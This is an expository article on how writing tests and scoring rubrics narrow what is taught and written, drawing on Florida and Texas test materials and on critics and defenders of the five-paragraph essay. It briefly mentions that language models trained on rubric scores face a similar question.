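# Construct narrowing and formulaic writing: what happens when teaching, or training, aims at a scoring rubric

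## How essays are scored and what construct narrowing means

Construct narrowing occurs when what schools teach, or what learners produce, shrinks to the part of an ability that a test scores. In testing, a "construct" is the ability a test is meant to measure, here the ability to write. The idea is central to a long dispute over American state writing tests. Critics hold that the tests, and the scoring rubrics that states publish with them, pushed schools to teach a few fixed structures instead of teaching writing more broadly. Others defend the structures as a help to learners, or blame something other than the rubrics. Developers of language models, the AI systems that generate text, now face a version of the same question, because they train some models on scores that a second model assigns with a rubric.

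A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as organisation and spelling, for scoring a piece of writing. It often describes levels of performance. Scorers either mark each criterion separately or weigh the criteria together into an overall mark.

### How scored essays spread

American testers have changed their minds more than once about whether a writing test should require writing. According to ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* (2004), a primer from an educators' association, they favoured long essay examinations early in the twentieth century. Mass testing in the 1940s required something quicker to mark, so they switched to multiple-choice questions, such as finding the error in a passage. Results on these questions correlate broadly with writing ability, but test-takers don't compose anything. From the 1970s, the large testing programmes increasingly added at least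 one essay.

State governments adopted essay tests because they were worried about literacy. Calhoon-Dillahunt (2024), in *The Politics and Public Policy of Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, points to alarming publications such as *Newsweek*'s "Why Johnny Can't Write" in 1975 and the national commission report *A Nation at Risk* in 1983. By the mid-1980s, about half the states ran direct writing assessments, in which pupils write a text. Florida's legislature ordered one in 1990. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then required regular statewide testing, with financial rewards and penalties, and by late 2004 almost every state had a direct writing assessment or would soon have one. White (2024), in *The Misuse of Writing Assessment for Political Purposes*, first published in 2005, found high school writing assessments in all but two states.

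That figure covers very different tests, including a multiple-choice one in Arkansas. *What Teachers Say About Different Kinds of Mandated State Writing Tests* (O'Neill, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2001 survey of high school English teachers in three states with three kinds of test. California's test was multiple choice and required no writing. In Georgia, pupils in their second-to-last year wrote one persuasive essay on demand, which they had to pass to graduate. Kentucky collected a portfolio of seven pieces from each final-year pupil, produced in ordinary lessons. The portfolio included a personal piece, two expository pieces, a letter to the reviewer, and a story, poem or play. Schools received money or faced sanctions based on the portfolio scores, but the state attached no consequences for pupils.

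Most of the argument about formula concerns the timed essay, and Florida documented its version in unusual detail.

### From essay to score

*FCAT Writing Lessons Learned* (2009), from the Florida Department of Education, describes the writing test in the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test (FCAT) as it ran from 2001 to 2008. Pupils in grades 4, 8 and 10, roughly ages nine to sixteen, had 45 minutes to plan and draft an answer to one of two prompts (topics with instructions), which the state assigned at random. One grade 8 prompt began with the statement that most teenagers have chores, and pupils then had to explain why chores are important for teenagers. Pupils had two pages for the essay and a separate planning sheet, which the state collected but did not score.

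Trained readers gave each essay a score from 1 to 6, with 0 for papers they could not score, such as blank or off-topic ones. They considered four elements: focus, which means keeping to a main idea; organisation, which covers the plan of the piece and the transitions between its parts; support, or the quality of the details and the choice of words; and conventions, such as punctuation, spelling and sentence structure. The rubric has a short description for every score. Three of the six levels for grade 4 come down to this:

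| Element | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Only slightly related to the topic, or little relevant information | Generally on the topic, perhaps with stray material | On the topic |
| Organisation | Little sign of a pattern or of transitions | A visible pattern, with possible lapses | A logical pattern with beginning, middle, conclusion and transitions |
| Support | Inadequate or illogical; limited words | Specific in some places, undeveloped in others; adequate words | Ample; precise words |
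| Conventions | Frequent basic errors | Common words usually correct; mostly simple sentences | Grammar generally correct; varied sentences |

To earn a 6, the top score, an essay in grade 8 or 10 also had to show insight into the writing situation, commitment to the subject and "freshness of expression". None of the three rubrics required a set number of paragraphs.

Florida scored essays holistically, which meant the reader gave one score to the whole essay and no separate marks for the four elements. According to ASCD, a test developer at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, compared this to answering the question "How was your flight?" The take-off, the cabin crew and the arrival time all affect the answer, but a safe landing counts for more than the film. In analytic scoring, each criterion gets its own mark. Georgia's readers scored the essay in four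 domains (content and organisation, style, conventions, sentence formation). Wisconsin's method fell between the two, with one rubric for composing and another for conventions. Analytic scoring makes the weights explicit, because somebody has to decide how to combine the separate marks. In holistic scoring, each reader weighs the elements mentally, so a teacher who sees a 4 cannot tell whether weak support or weak spelling kept the essay from getting a 5.

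Readers can interpret words like "adequate" and "ample" in many ways. Testers narrow the range with benchmark papers, which are real or sample essays that accompany a rubric and show what a given score looks like. (They are also called anchor papers or exemplar papers. Florida's own documents use "benchmark" to mean an item in the state's curriculum standards.) Florida published one by a fourth-grader on why jumping rope is fun, which earned a 4. The pupil opens with three reasons: the tricks, the chance to use more than one rope, and always having more to learn. Each reason gets its own paragraph, starting with "First of all", "Additionly" or "Finally", and the last paragraph repeats all three. The commentary describes an apparent plan and mostly list-like support. A paper that earned a 6, written for a story prompt, is about a family whose dice break during a board game. Its commentary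 cites ample development, effective dialogue and generally precise wording.

Readers train on such papers until they share a standard. Usually, two readers then score each essay, the second without knowing the first one's score. If the scores match or differ by one point, the testing programme typically averages them; if the gap is wider, the essay usually goes to a third reader. Florida's results include half points such as 3.5, which this kind of averaging would produce. Teachers could study the training papers too, because in July 2008 the state sent school districts a CD of the annotated papers it had used to train its readers.

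### Writing to a fixed form

The jump-rope essay is a five-paragraph essay, also called a five-paragraph theme: an introduction with a thesis, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion. The form is older than the state tests. Here is an invented example, much shortened, on the Florida prompt about chores:

> Most teenagers have chores. Chores are important because they teach responsibility, help the family and prepare teenagers to live alone.
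>
> First, chores teach responsibility. I feed our dog every morning, and if I forget, he goes hungry.
>
> Second, chores help the family. My mother works late, so my brother and I cook on Tuesdays.
>
> Third, chores prepare teenagers to live alone. My cousin went to college without knowing how to wash a shirt.
>
> In conclusion, chores are important because they teach responsibility, help the family and prepare teenagers to live alone.

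A writer who has memorized this form knows before seeing the prompt that the essay will give three reasons, list them in the introduction and list them again in the conclusion. Even a writer with one very good reason has to find two more. Writing is formulaic when its structure or wording is fixed before the writer considers the subject. By this definition, a formulaic essay may be good or bad.

The Schaffer method applies the same idea to sentences. Jane Schaffer, a teacher in San Diego, began offering training and a 45-day curriculum in 1995, for pupils who struggled to structure an essay. Schaffer designed it at first for personal narratives and essays about literature. A body paragraph in the method has eight sentences in a set order:

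1. a topic sentence;
2. a concrete detail, such as a fact, a quotation or an event from the plot;
3. a sentence of commentary on that detail;
4. another sentence of commentary on it;
5. a new concrete detail;
6. a sentence of commentary on the new detail;
7. another sentence of commentary on it;
8. a concluding sentence.

A detail and its two comments make up a "chunk". Paragraphs may run longer than eight sentences, but they must keep the ratio of one detail to two comments. Teachers reinforce the pattern with coloured pens, or have pupils write "fact, opinion, opinion" down the margin. Schaffer preferred essays of four paragraphs, so a pupil could follow the method exactly and never write a five-paragraph essay.

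Wording can be part of the formula as well. Commentary sentences in the Schaffer method often begin with a stock phrase such as "This shows that", and a pupil can also memorise whole sentences that fit any prompt.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Validity concerns whether a pupil's score means what people take it to mean. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation rather than of the test itself. On that view, a 5 from Florida might be good evidence that a pupil can draft a focused essay on an assigned topic in 45 minutes, but much weaker evidence that the pupil writes well in general. Messick named two major threats to such interpretations and held that both are present in every assessment.

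Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Florida's pupils could not choose their subject, look anything up or come back to a draft the next day, and in 2008 the tenth-graders wrote only to persuade. The Florida Department of Education cautioned that it did not claim a score reflected everything a pupil knew about the writing process. A scoring criterion can also be too narrow. White remembers a California school district that defined coherence as a paragraph containing three sentences, so any three sentences counted as coherent.

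Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ reliably because of something other than the ability being tested. Sometimes the extra factor makes the task harder. A prompt about skiing would hold back a pupil who had never seen snow, and test developers try out prompts in advance partly to catch such cases. A time limit can also hold back pupils writing in a second language. O'Neill and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that more time allows a more accurate measure of those pupils' ability.

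The extra factor can also make the task easier. Messick's example is a musician who has already practised the piece used in a sight-reading test. The musician gets a high mark, but the mark is a poor guide to how well they sight-read. The equivalent in a writing test would be a pupil who arrives with a memorised opening paragraph that suits any topic.

Messick warned that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". The five-paragraph essay raises the same difficulty. If the ability to write includes arranging material in a known form, a pupil who has practised the form and scores well has earned the points. If it means working out what structure a particular subject needs, some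 of those points reflect rehearsal. People who define writing ability differently can therefore disagree about whether a classroom's scores are too high, even when they agree on all the facts about the classroom.

### Where narrowing can happen

Construct narrowing is a broader term than construct underrepresentation, which is a fault in a test. A claim about construct narrowing may concern the test, the teaching or the writing.

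A narrow test samples only part of the ability it is meant to measure. Anyone can check for this by reading the prompts, time limits, rubric and benchmark papers.

Teaching narrows when teachers spend less time on skills the test doesn't score. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Smith, who observed teachers switching from drafting and revision to worksheets on grammar, capital letters and punctuation as their district's test date approached. Testing specialists call any effect of a test on teaching "washback", and states have often wanted it. In a 1997 survey, 46 of the 50 states had a statewide assessment in writing or another subject, and 43 named improving instruction as a purpose. To find out whether teaching has narrowed, a researcher has to survey teachers or observe their classes, preferably before and after a test is introduced.

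Writing narrows when texts become less varied, for instance when a pupil who used to structure stories and arguments differently starts writing everything in five paragraphs. Evidence of this narrowing has to come from the texts themselves.

Critics such as George Hillocks argue that narrow tests lead to narrow teaching, which leads to narrow writing, but neither step is inevitable. A teacher whose pupils face a 45-minute essay test in February may still spend the autumn on long projects. Another may teach the five-paragraph essay in a school with no writing test, out of habit or because it is easier to mark. Pupils may also use a formula only on test day, in which case identical test essays are poor evidence of how they write the rest of the year. When a language model is trained on rubric scores, the scores shape its writing more directly, because no teacher decides how much attention to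 pay to them.

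## The argument that tests and rubrics produce formulaic writing

George Hillocks, a professor of English at the University of Chicago, made the fullest case against the state tests. He and several research assistants studied the writing tests of Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas, in a project that involved more than 350 teachers, administrators and state officials. They also examined the tests of most other states. Hillocks published a book, *The Testing Trap*, in 2002. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) concentrates on persuasive essays, because that is where most curricula expect pupils to reason.

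Hillocks blames several parts of the test rather than a single badly worded rubric. In his account, the prompt, the criteria and the benchmark papers each make it easier to succeed without evidence. Schools under pressure to raise their scores then teach pupils a structure that works on any subject.

### Writing without information

For one prompt on the Texas exit-level test, which pupils had to pass to graduate from high school, they had to write to their senator about whether all teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. They had to take a position and give convincing reasons. The prompt mentioned a few possible jobs, such as cleaning parks, but included nothing about the scheme's cost, its legality or the results of similar schemes.

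New Jersey's sample test for eighth-graders had the same gap. In its prompt, students celebrating a soccer championship have torn up the field, and the principal has decided to pay for the repairs with money raised by all the school clubs. Pupils had to write to the school newspaper about the decision, using "examples, facts, and other evidence". The prompt did not include the cost of the repairs or how much the clubs usually raised, so a pupil who wanted a figure had to invent one.

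Neither pupils nor teachers knew the topic beforehand, so nobody could read up on it. Some states allowed little time, such as 40 minutes in Illinois, but Texas allowed nearly a full school day. Hillocks thinks most adults would fail there too, because without data on school uniforms or a longer school year they would have only general opinions to offer. His argument therefore depends more on the missing information than on the time limit. The time limit matters more to the separate complaint that a timed essay leaves no room for revision. Tim Newfields, reviewing *The Testing Trap* in the language-testing newsletter *Shiken* (2006), notes that another critic called most such tests "tests of drafting".

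The lack of information also affects what scorers can reward. Directors of state tests told Hillocks that they could not hold pupils responsible for content. Scorers can hardly take marks off for missing facts when the state provides none, but they can still reward what any pupil could supply on any subject, such as a clear position, a visible plan and plenty of explanation.

Texas and Illinois called that last quality "elaboration". The Texas Education Agency, which ran the state's test, defined it as developing each idea thoroughly with specific details, and gave it more space than anything else in the scoring guide. In many interviews, Texas teachers called it the most important criterion for passing in every grade.

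One supervisor told Hillocks that she walked around the room during the test and encouraged pupils to write more, which was illegal in Texas. She did not ask for better material. Such encouragement may at least make pupils write more. Hillocks cites 1982 research by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who found that pupils write about as much as they would say in one turn of a conversation, stop before they run out of ideas, and add a similar amount if someone encourages them. Whether the extra sentences raise the score depends on what scorers accept as elaboration, and teachers had to look at the samples to find that out.

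### What Texas accepted as a full argument

Hillocks analysed the samples with a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). A claim is what the writer wants the reader to accept. Evidence, which Toulmin also calls grounds, is the facts that support the claim. A warrant is a general rule that explains why those facts support the claim, and backing is whatever justifies the warrant if someone challenges it.

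In Hillocks's example, a teenager wants to persuade a parent that she should buy a particular used 1996 Camry. One of her reasons is that the car is in good condition. This is itself a claim (Hillocks calls it a subclaim), so it needs evidence, such as the tyres' tread depth or a mechanic's report. She might also mention that the current owner is a 67-year-old grandmother. That helps only if the parent accepts the warrant that older women tend to drive carefully and look after their cars.

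The Texas guide gave teachers a series of sample reasons on the community service prompt, from a "bare reason" to one that the agency called "fully elaborated". The writer of the fully elaborated sample opposes compulsory service because it would interfere with plans for college or work. Hillocks finds five subclaims under that main claim:

| Subclaim, in paraphrase | Support in the sample |
|---|---|
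| A year out of education will make college-bound students lose most of their knowledge | None |
| Their chances of high grades will suffer | None, apart from the unsupported subclaim above |
| Some graduates, including the writer, plan to work to pay for necessities | The writer pays $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance |
| Keeping up payments on a first loan helps to establish good credit | None |
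| Some people have to help their parents with rent, groceries and medical bills | None |

The car payment is the only piece of evidence, and Hillocks doubts that a Nissan 280 ZX is a necessity. The sentence about credit comes where a warrant would go, but it does not explain why the payment shows a need to work for necessities. (Hillocks is a little inconsistent here, since he first says that the sentence fails as a warrant and then says that the passage has one.) The rest of the paragraph consists of more assertions.

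Hillocks sets a high standard for a teenager's paragraph. Most readers would accept without proof that some families depend on a teenager's wages, and writers often leave out a warrant they expect readers to share. His objection to the point about grades is stronger. Whether students who take a year off do worse at college is a factual question, and the writer asserts an answer without supporting it. Teachers would also have learned from the label "fully elaborated" that a reason of this kind needed nothing more. A teacher who compared this paragraph with the weaker samples could reasonably conclude that pupils should add reasons, and had no cause to teach them how to support one.

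Whole essays from the guide support the same conclusion. In one top-scoring paper, the writer argues that a year is too long to be away from study, while the three months between school and college are long enough to rest but too short to forget valuable material. To show that a year would be harmful, the writer then cites personal experience of how easy it is to forget material over a three-month summer, which contradicts the earlier point. The writer also claims that a year of service would devastate a college athlete's prospects, but supports this only by restating it. In its commentary, the agency credits the paper with "convincing evidence".

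A short letter scored two levels lower and barely passed. Its writer says that unpaid service is unfair, that most graduates will go to college and need summer jobs to pay for it, and that driving around town to do the service costs money. The writer then suggests using people who receive unemployment benefits instead. Hillocks points out that this undermines the main objection, because if the state may conscript the unemployed for unpaid work, unpaid conscription cannot be unfair in itself. The agency praised the suggestion as added elaboration and found "a minimally sufficient amount of evidence", but the guide never explained what counts as evidence. Hillocks calls this kind of writing "blether", his Scottish grandmother's word for talk that goes on to no purpose.

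The commentaries are his best evidence because they show state officials calling unsupported statements "evidence". But the letter that passed has four paragraphs, and only one contains anything like a list of reasons. These papers show that Texas asked for little evidence, but not that it asked for five paragraphs.

### A structure for any prompt

Hillocks argues that teachers turn to the five-paragraph essay as a reliable way to meet such a standard. Under pressure to raise scores, they study the scoring guides, see that essays need organisation but little reasoning, and prepare pupils accordingly. He says this happened both in Texas, where the stakes were high, and in Illinois, where they were low, so it does not seem to require heavy penalties.

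The form suits test conditions. A pupil can learn the plan without knowing the topic. Three opinions are easier to produce from memory than one argument with evidence, and each gives the pupil something to elaborate. Words such as "first" and "next" make the organisation obvious to a scorer with many essays to read.

ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* (2004) describes a teacher who felt obliged by standardised testing to give pupils a plan that covered almost every sentence of an essay. A pupil could follow it without deciding anything about the subject. In the three-sentence introduction, pupils restated the prompt in the first or second sentence, and the third was a thesis listing three points in the order they would appear. Each body paragraph began with a topic sentence, followed by four or five sentences of discussion, one of them compound, and the last sentence referred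 back to the thesis. The conclusion restated the thesis and the prompt.

Families could pick up the same lesson. A columnist for the Lake Highlands Advocate, a local publication in Texas, explained the state test to parents with a "mathematical formula" from her own household, in which an introduction plus three assertions, each with a supporting detail, equals the conclusion. Her high-scoring sample proposes an after-school art club and gives its reasons under "First", "Second" and "Third". It includes the hope that children who make beautiful things will feel better about themselves and might then get better grades, but it gives no evidence about art clubs. Her low-scoring sample, about basketball, wanders from the fun of the game to the cost and the arguments it might cause. It at least mentions some disadvantages, but it dismisses them with "oh well".

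In LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Theme Teaches "Beyond the Test"*, Bruce Bowles, who directs a university writing centre in Texas, adds that testing companies might favour the form because they need scorers to agree. The usual target is a reliability of 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement, and each serious disagreement costs money to resolve. A company can train scorers to check for a thesis with three points, for topic sentences and for a conclusion that restates the argument. Training them to agree on whether an essay is interesting is much harder. Bowles concedes that actual scoring may be less mechanical than this. None of Florida's rubrics required a set number of paragraphs, so any preference for the form there would have had to come from the scorers' habits or the training papers.

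Hillocks also speculates that governors and legislators who campaign on education favor easy tests because scores rise more readily on them. His one example is Illinois, which made some exams more complex, saw scores fall, and soon had a new superintendent. This doesn't establish why the superintendent changed, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this speculation.

### Scores as a measure of compliance

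Hillocks complains that scorers accept weak arguments. Linda Mabry, an education researcher, had gone further a few years earlier in *Writing to the Rubric* (1999). She accepted that standardising a writing test makes the scores more reliable and easier to compare, but argued that good writing demands individual expression, so writing that fits a standard is not good writing.

States write rubrics to guide scorers, but Mabry thought rubrics had also become "agents of control" over what teachers teach and value. Scorers agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about subtler qualities, so a state that needs scorers to agree has a reason to emphasise spelling and organisation in its rubric. Teachers who follow the rubric then emphasise them too. She also cited research in which pupils who complied with the rubric tended to get higher scores but produced "vacuous" writing.

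If that is right, a high score mainly shows that the pupil followed the rubric. In Messick's terms, the rubric leaves out part of the ability to write, and pupils gain points for a different skill, following the rubric. This is a more serious charge than leniency, because a lenient scorer gives good marks to weak and strong essays alike, whereas on Mabry's account pupils can gain marks by making their essays emptier. Her claim needs evidence that scores and quality diverge, which the samples in a scoring guide cannot provide.

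Mabry objected to the rubrics then in use, rather than to all rubrics, because they demanded "compliance to dismembered definitions of writing". Martins (2008), in *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, also reads her as objecting to those rubrics and their model of writing, since any classroom activity compels and constrains pupils in some way. The assessment reformer Grant Wiggins similarly complained that the rubrics he had seen in "every district and state" stressed rules and format over the power and insight of the words, and a state could answer both complaints by writing a better rubric.

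### Objections to rubrics as such

Other critics believe that a better rubric would not help, because readers do not judge writing by adding up qualities from a list. Thomas Newkirk, a professor of English at the University of New Hampshire, admits in *A Mania for Rubrics* (2000) that he cheats when he uses one. He forms an overall impression of the paper, then adjusts the categories until they produce the mark he has already chosen. A good paper holds his interest as he reads, while a weak one loses it, perhaps because it has too little detail or too much, or dialogue that reveals nothing about a character. A low mark for "organisation" does not show the pupil where the reader lost interest. He argues that rubrics treat quality as a property of the text, when it is really the writing's effect on a reader.

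Newkirk describes a teacher who prepared kindergarten children for a drawing test by showing them a picture that had earned a 4 and pointing out the green and brown ground, the tree, the sky, the clouds and the sun. The children then made pictures to meet the requirements, rated each other's work, and revised until every picture had reached level 4 or gone up at least one level. Newkirk found the story in an article that presented the lesson as a success. But the higher scores are little evidence that anyone had learned to draw, since the children may well have improved their scores just by adding features such as a tree and a sun.

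Bob Broad, a specialist in writing assessment, traces the problem to the origin of the modern rubric. In *To Tell the Truth* (2003), he retells a 1961 study by Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the Educational Testing Service. They asked 53 readers from six fields to grade 300 student papers on a nine-point scale, but gave the readers no shared standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated grades.

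The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many measurements, to reduce these to five: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Broad says that nearly every large writing assessment since then has used some version of that list.

The researchers wrote that competent readers "will genuinely differ in tastes and standards", but they called the spread of grades "disturbing" and looked for ways to reduce it. Broad thinks they should have studied the differences instead. He thinks a rubric misleads people about what teachers value, because it lists a few important criteria and omits dozens that also affect the judgement, such as interest and tone.

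Broad spent a year listening to members of a university English department discuss student writing, in a programme that had no rubric, to find out what readers value. Maja Wilson, a high school English teacher, discusses his results in *The View from Somewhere* (ASCD, 2007). Broad found 89 distinct categories, while a typical rubric has four to seven. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because many of the 89 may overlap, much as Diederich's 55 categories reduced to five factors. Broad's results also come from a single department. Still, they are good evidence that teachers who can say anything about a paper bring up far more than a rubric covers.

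Broad objects to rubrics whether or not they make readers judge alike. If a rubric does, the university judges students by narrower values than their own instructors taught them. If it doesn't, readers are using criteria that the rubric omits, and the published rubric misinforms everyone. But the first objection assumes that instructors still teach more than the rubric contains, whereas Hillocks and Mabry fear that teaching will shrink to match it. Where that has happened, construct narrowing replaces the mismatch Broad describes, so the two complaints can hardly both be true of the same classroom at the same time, though each may be true of different ones.

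Wilson describes a session in which teachers from one district scored a sixth-grader's paper. All but one wanted to give it a 4, a high score. The other teacher found it vacuous and would go no higher than a 2. The session leader took the group through the rubric's categories, including mechanics, sentence fluency and organisation, until the dissenting teacher had to concede that by the rubric it was a 4. Wilson admits that a category for originality might have given the teacher a chance to defend her score. But Wilson doubts that adding categories would solve the problem, because the procedure is meant to produce agreement and even 15 categories would leave out most of what readers notice.

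Rubrics can also miss the strengths of good writing. *Making it Messy* (Petersen, 2009), a review of Wilson's book *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment*, describes how Wilson was moved by a poem by a pupil named Krystal. Wilson tried scoring it with Michigan's state rubric and then with 6+1 Trait, a widely used commercial rubric, but neither captured what made the poem good. Wilson proposes that teachers respond as individual readers, tell pupils what they experienced as they read, and let pupils weigh conflicting responses.

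In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, the education writer Alfie Kohn (2006) argues that the problem is "inherent to the very idea of rubrics", so redesigning them will not solve it. Many critics complain that words like "adequate" are too vague to produce consistent scores. Kohn worries more about rubrics that do produce consistency, because readers can all learn to give a 4 to the same things once they set their own judgement aside.

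Kohn worries most about giving rubrics to pupils. A Michigan teacher told him that her students seemed unable to work without a grid listing every requirement and its point value, and that they were unwilling to take risks. He connects this with psychological research in which students who concentrate on how well they are performing think more superficially and lose interest in the work. By his own account, though, this research applies to any assessment that keeps students asking how they are doing, so it counts against letter grades as much as rubrics. He also accepts that a rubric might help a teacher plan a unit, as long as it is one source among several.

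### Tests and rubrics as separate causes

These critics are often cited together in attacks on formulaic writing, but they disagree about the remedy. Hillocks does not object to rubrics in general, and he wrote a scoring guide himself for an alternative test in which raters looked for evidence, warrants and rebuttals. If he is right, pupils should write better arguments when a test supplies information and scorers insist that they use it. Kohn and Wilson would expect his guide to produce a new kind of compliance, perhaps with every pupil including one rebuttal.

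These causes can also occur separately. If a teacher uses a rubric in a course with no state test, Kohn's and Wilson's objections apply in full, but most of Hillocks's do not. A teacher can also insist on a formula that the rubric never mentions. In Rethinking Schools' *Reclaiming Assessment*, a teacher from Portland, Oregon, describes a meeting where colleagues scored pupils' papers from across the district. One of them kept giving the lowest possible marks. When asked why, she said she counted the paragraphs and gave all ones to any paper that did not have five. Her colleagues discussed the five-paragraph essay with her and went back to the model papers and the rubric, and the rubric helped them challenge her formula.

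### Evidence for each link

The test documents confirm the first part of Hillocks's argument, that Texas gave pupils no information and accepted very little evidence in their essays. The state chose the benchmark papers to show its official standard, so they are especially good evidence of that standard but weaker evidence of how readers scored thousands of ordinary essays.

The documents cannot show how teachers responded, so Hillocks relies on interviews. Formulaic teaching was common in the Texas and Illinois interviews and rare in those from Kentucky and New York. Newfields complains that *The Testing Trap* reports such results as percentages without sample sizes. Even sample sizes would not rule out that teachers taught the five-paragraph essay before the tests existed.

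Formulaic essays may not score higher than others. If teachers are wrong about what scorers want, pupils are giving up other ways of writing without improving their scores. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores of formulaic essays with those of other essays on the same prompt. Testing Mabry's charge also requires readers who judge quality without the rubric, because the official scores alone cannot show whether an essay that received a 5 is empty.

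## The argument for keeping formulas and rubrics

People can defend formulas without defending rubrics, and vice versa. Jane Schaffer offered teachers a formula. James Popham, an emeritus professor of education at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks a good rubric can greatly improve teaching but that most rubrics in use don't improve it. Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein wrote *They Say / I Say*, a textbook of sentence templates, but they criticise the five-paragraph essay.

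### A first structure for beginners

Teachers who defend the five-paragraph essay usually describe it as a starting point. Kerri Smith, a professor at Fairleigh Dickinson University who taught first-year composition, made this case in 2006. Smith's main claim, quoted in a blog post by high school English teacher Emma Nichols, was that students who know the form intimately are "almost without exception" better prepared for college writing. But Smith could only observe students who had reached college, and those who knew the form well may also have read more or gone to better schools.

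Byung-In Seo followed in 2007 with *Defending the Five-Paragraph Essay*, which draws on experience with students at risk of failing. Seo compares writing to building a house. Every house needs a foundation, walls and a roof, and the owner's individuality comes later, in the decoration. Quentin Vieregge's *The Five-Paragraph Essay is Rhetorically Sound*, published on LibreTexts, finds the same idea in David Gugin's work on students learning English as a second language. Gugin assumes that their main difficulty is organising an idea. In his view, once they have a structure, they can think about what to put in it.

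Some teachers came to this view after trying something looser. For *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?*, Sawchuk (2016) interviewed Mark Anderson, a New York teacher who had worked at a school that used a free-form "workshop" model. Anderson found that it didn't work well for pupils with disabilities or those with weak spelling and grammar. The five-paragraph form at least got them to state their ideas clearly, even when the ideas were very literal. In Nichols's first year, her tenth-graders wrote incoherent memoirs, and their first analysis papers weren't much better, so her team went back to the five-paragraph essay and taught it a piece at a time.

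None of these teachers wants pupils to write this way forever. Nunnally (1991), in *Breaking the Five-Paragraph-Theme Barrier*, compares the form to a bicycle with training wheels and considers it fine as long as people understand its purpose. Schaffer likewise wrote of the eight-sentence paragraph that "students may leave it once they understand it". By Schaffer's account, some left it early, while others kept it because with it they knew what to do with a blank page.

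Mark Wiley's *The Popularity of Formulaic Writing (and Why We Need to Resist)* (2000) is a useful reply because Wiley concedes so much. Wiley coordinated the composition courses at California State University, Long Beach, and talked to high school teachers who used the Schaffer method. Several had seen struggling pupils improve rapidly. Pupils learned to separate fact from opinion and to comment on a quotation instead of dropping it in. Wiley thinks this is a real achievement for someone with no idea what an essay looks like.

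But Wiley found that Schaffer insisted pupils master the pattern before going beyond it, yet gave them nothing to move on to: "there is no next". Most of the teachers feared that pupils would become dependent on the formula. They thought it belonged in grades 9 and 10 and that pupils should have outgrown it by grade 11, but they did not know what to teach then. One pupil was so pleased with his results that he asked whether he could use the formula for everything he wrote.

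Wiley explains the difficulty with a distinction from James Collins, who studied struggling writers in grades 5 to 12. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts about writing, such as that a body paragraph has a topic sentence and supporting details. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as find a comment worth making about a detail. Conditional knowledge is knowing when a particular choice suits the task. The Schaffer method teaches declarative knowledge but little of the other two. Schaffer acknowledged that pupils resist writing commentary because it requires them to say what they think, yet the planning exercises mostly produce topic sentences and details. Pupils therefore get the least help with the part they find hardest. Wiley suspects that the method mainly benefits pupils who are already used to giving opinions at home and at school.

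Schaffer also had a weak basis for the rule of two comments to each detail. The rule came from counting words in hundreds of essays, where those with high grades had at least twice as much commentary as detail. This is decent evidence that good essays contain a lot of commentary, but it doesn't show that a pupil who writes two comments after every detail will write a good essay.

Wiley would keep the Schaffer pattern but teach it as a strategy that writers choose for a reason. It can help pupils remember to comment on every quotation in a timed exam on a novel, but it would make them sound mechanical in an autobiographical essay for a college application. Pupils could also explore their reactions in any form they liked in early drafts and use the pattern only when revising.

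Brannon, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *The Five-Paragraph Essay and the Deficit Model of Education*, answered Smith and Seo by name. They doubt that teachers who plan to start with the form and move on reach the promised second stage. In their account, these teachers instead spend weeks checking that pupils have written topic sentences with two supporting examples, inserted transitions and decorated their paragraphs with vocabulary words. The "deficit model" in their title means treating pupils, especially struggling ones, mainly in terms of the skills they lack. They add that filling in blanks trains working-class children for monotonous jobs following orders. They may be right about the low expectations, but the claim about jobs needs evidence of what work the pupils went on to do.

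There are plenty of stories about pupils who did not move on from the formula. Gustafson (2021), in *Unmasking the Mythical Narrative Surrounding the Five-Paragraph Essay*, recalls asking a college instructor for permission to write more than five paragraphs and getting a funny look. The former teacher who wrote ASCD's *Beyond the Five-Paragraph Essay* (2014) describes a pupil, Brandon, who had five or six examples for an essay on a novel and thought he might have to change his thesis because he only needed three. Tremmel, in *Laying Our Burden Down* (2015), quotes Mike Rose's 1980 research on college students with writer's block. One of them, Laurel, included a paragraph she knew was irrelevant, because she had learned that an essay must make at least three points.

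Laurel's case is especially telling because she could see that the rule was spoiling her paper and followed it anyway. Still, writers collected these stories because something had gone wrong, so they would probably have left out a student who learned the form at fourteen and dropped it at sixteen without any trouble.

Some teachers do plan the second stage. Melissa Mazzaferro, a Connecticut middle school teacher whom Sawchuk also interviewed, teaches pupils to support a controlling idea but doesn't hold them to three points. When she helped older pupils with college application essays, any five-paragraph essay had to be thrown out. This is roughly what Susanna Benko recommends. According to Vieregge's summary, Benko thinks the form can work as scaffolding but becomes a problem when neither teacher nor pupil removes it.

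Other defenders say writers need not abandon the form, because it is flexible. In *The Five-Paragraph Essay*, a blog post rebutting Brannon and colleagues, RayS. (2008) maintains that the introduction may run to several paragraphs and the thesis to more than one sentence, and that the critics' own article follows the model. In EdSurge's *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay Dead?* (2017), a retired professor named Allen calls a dissertation chapter a much more elaborate version of the same thing. But if a form can have any number of paragraphs and points, it amounts to little more than saying what you will argue, arguing it and concluding. Few critics object to that flexible form, which differs from the rule about the number three that Brandon and Laurel had learned.

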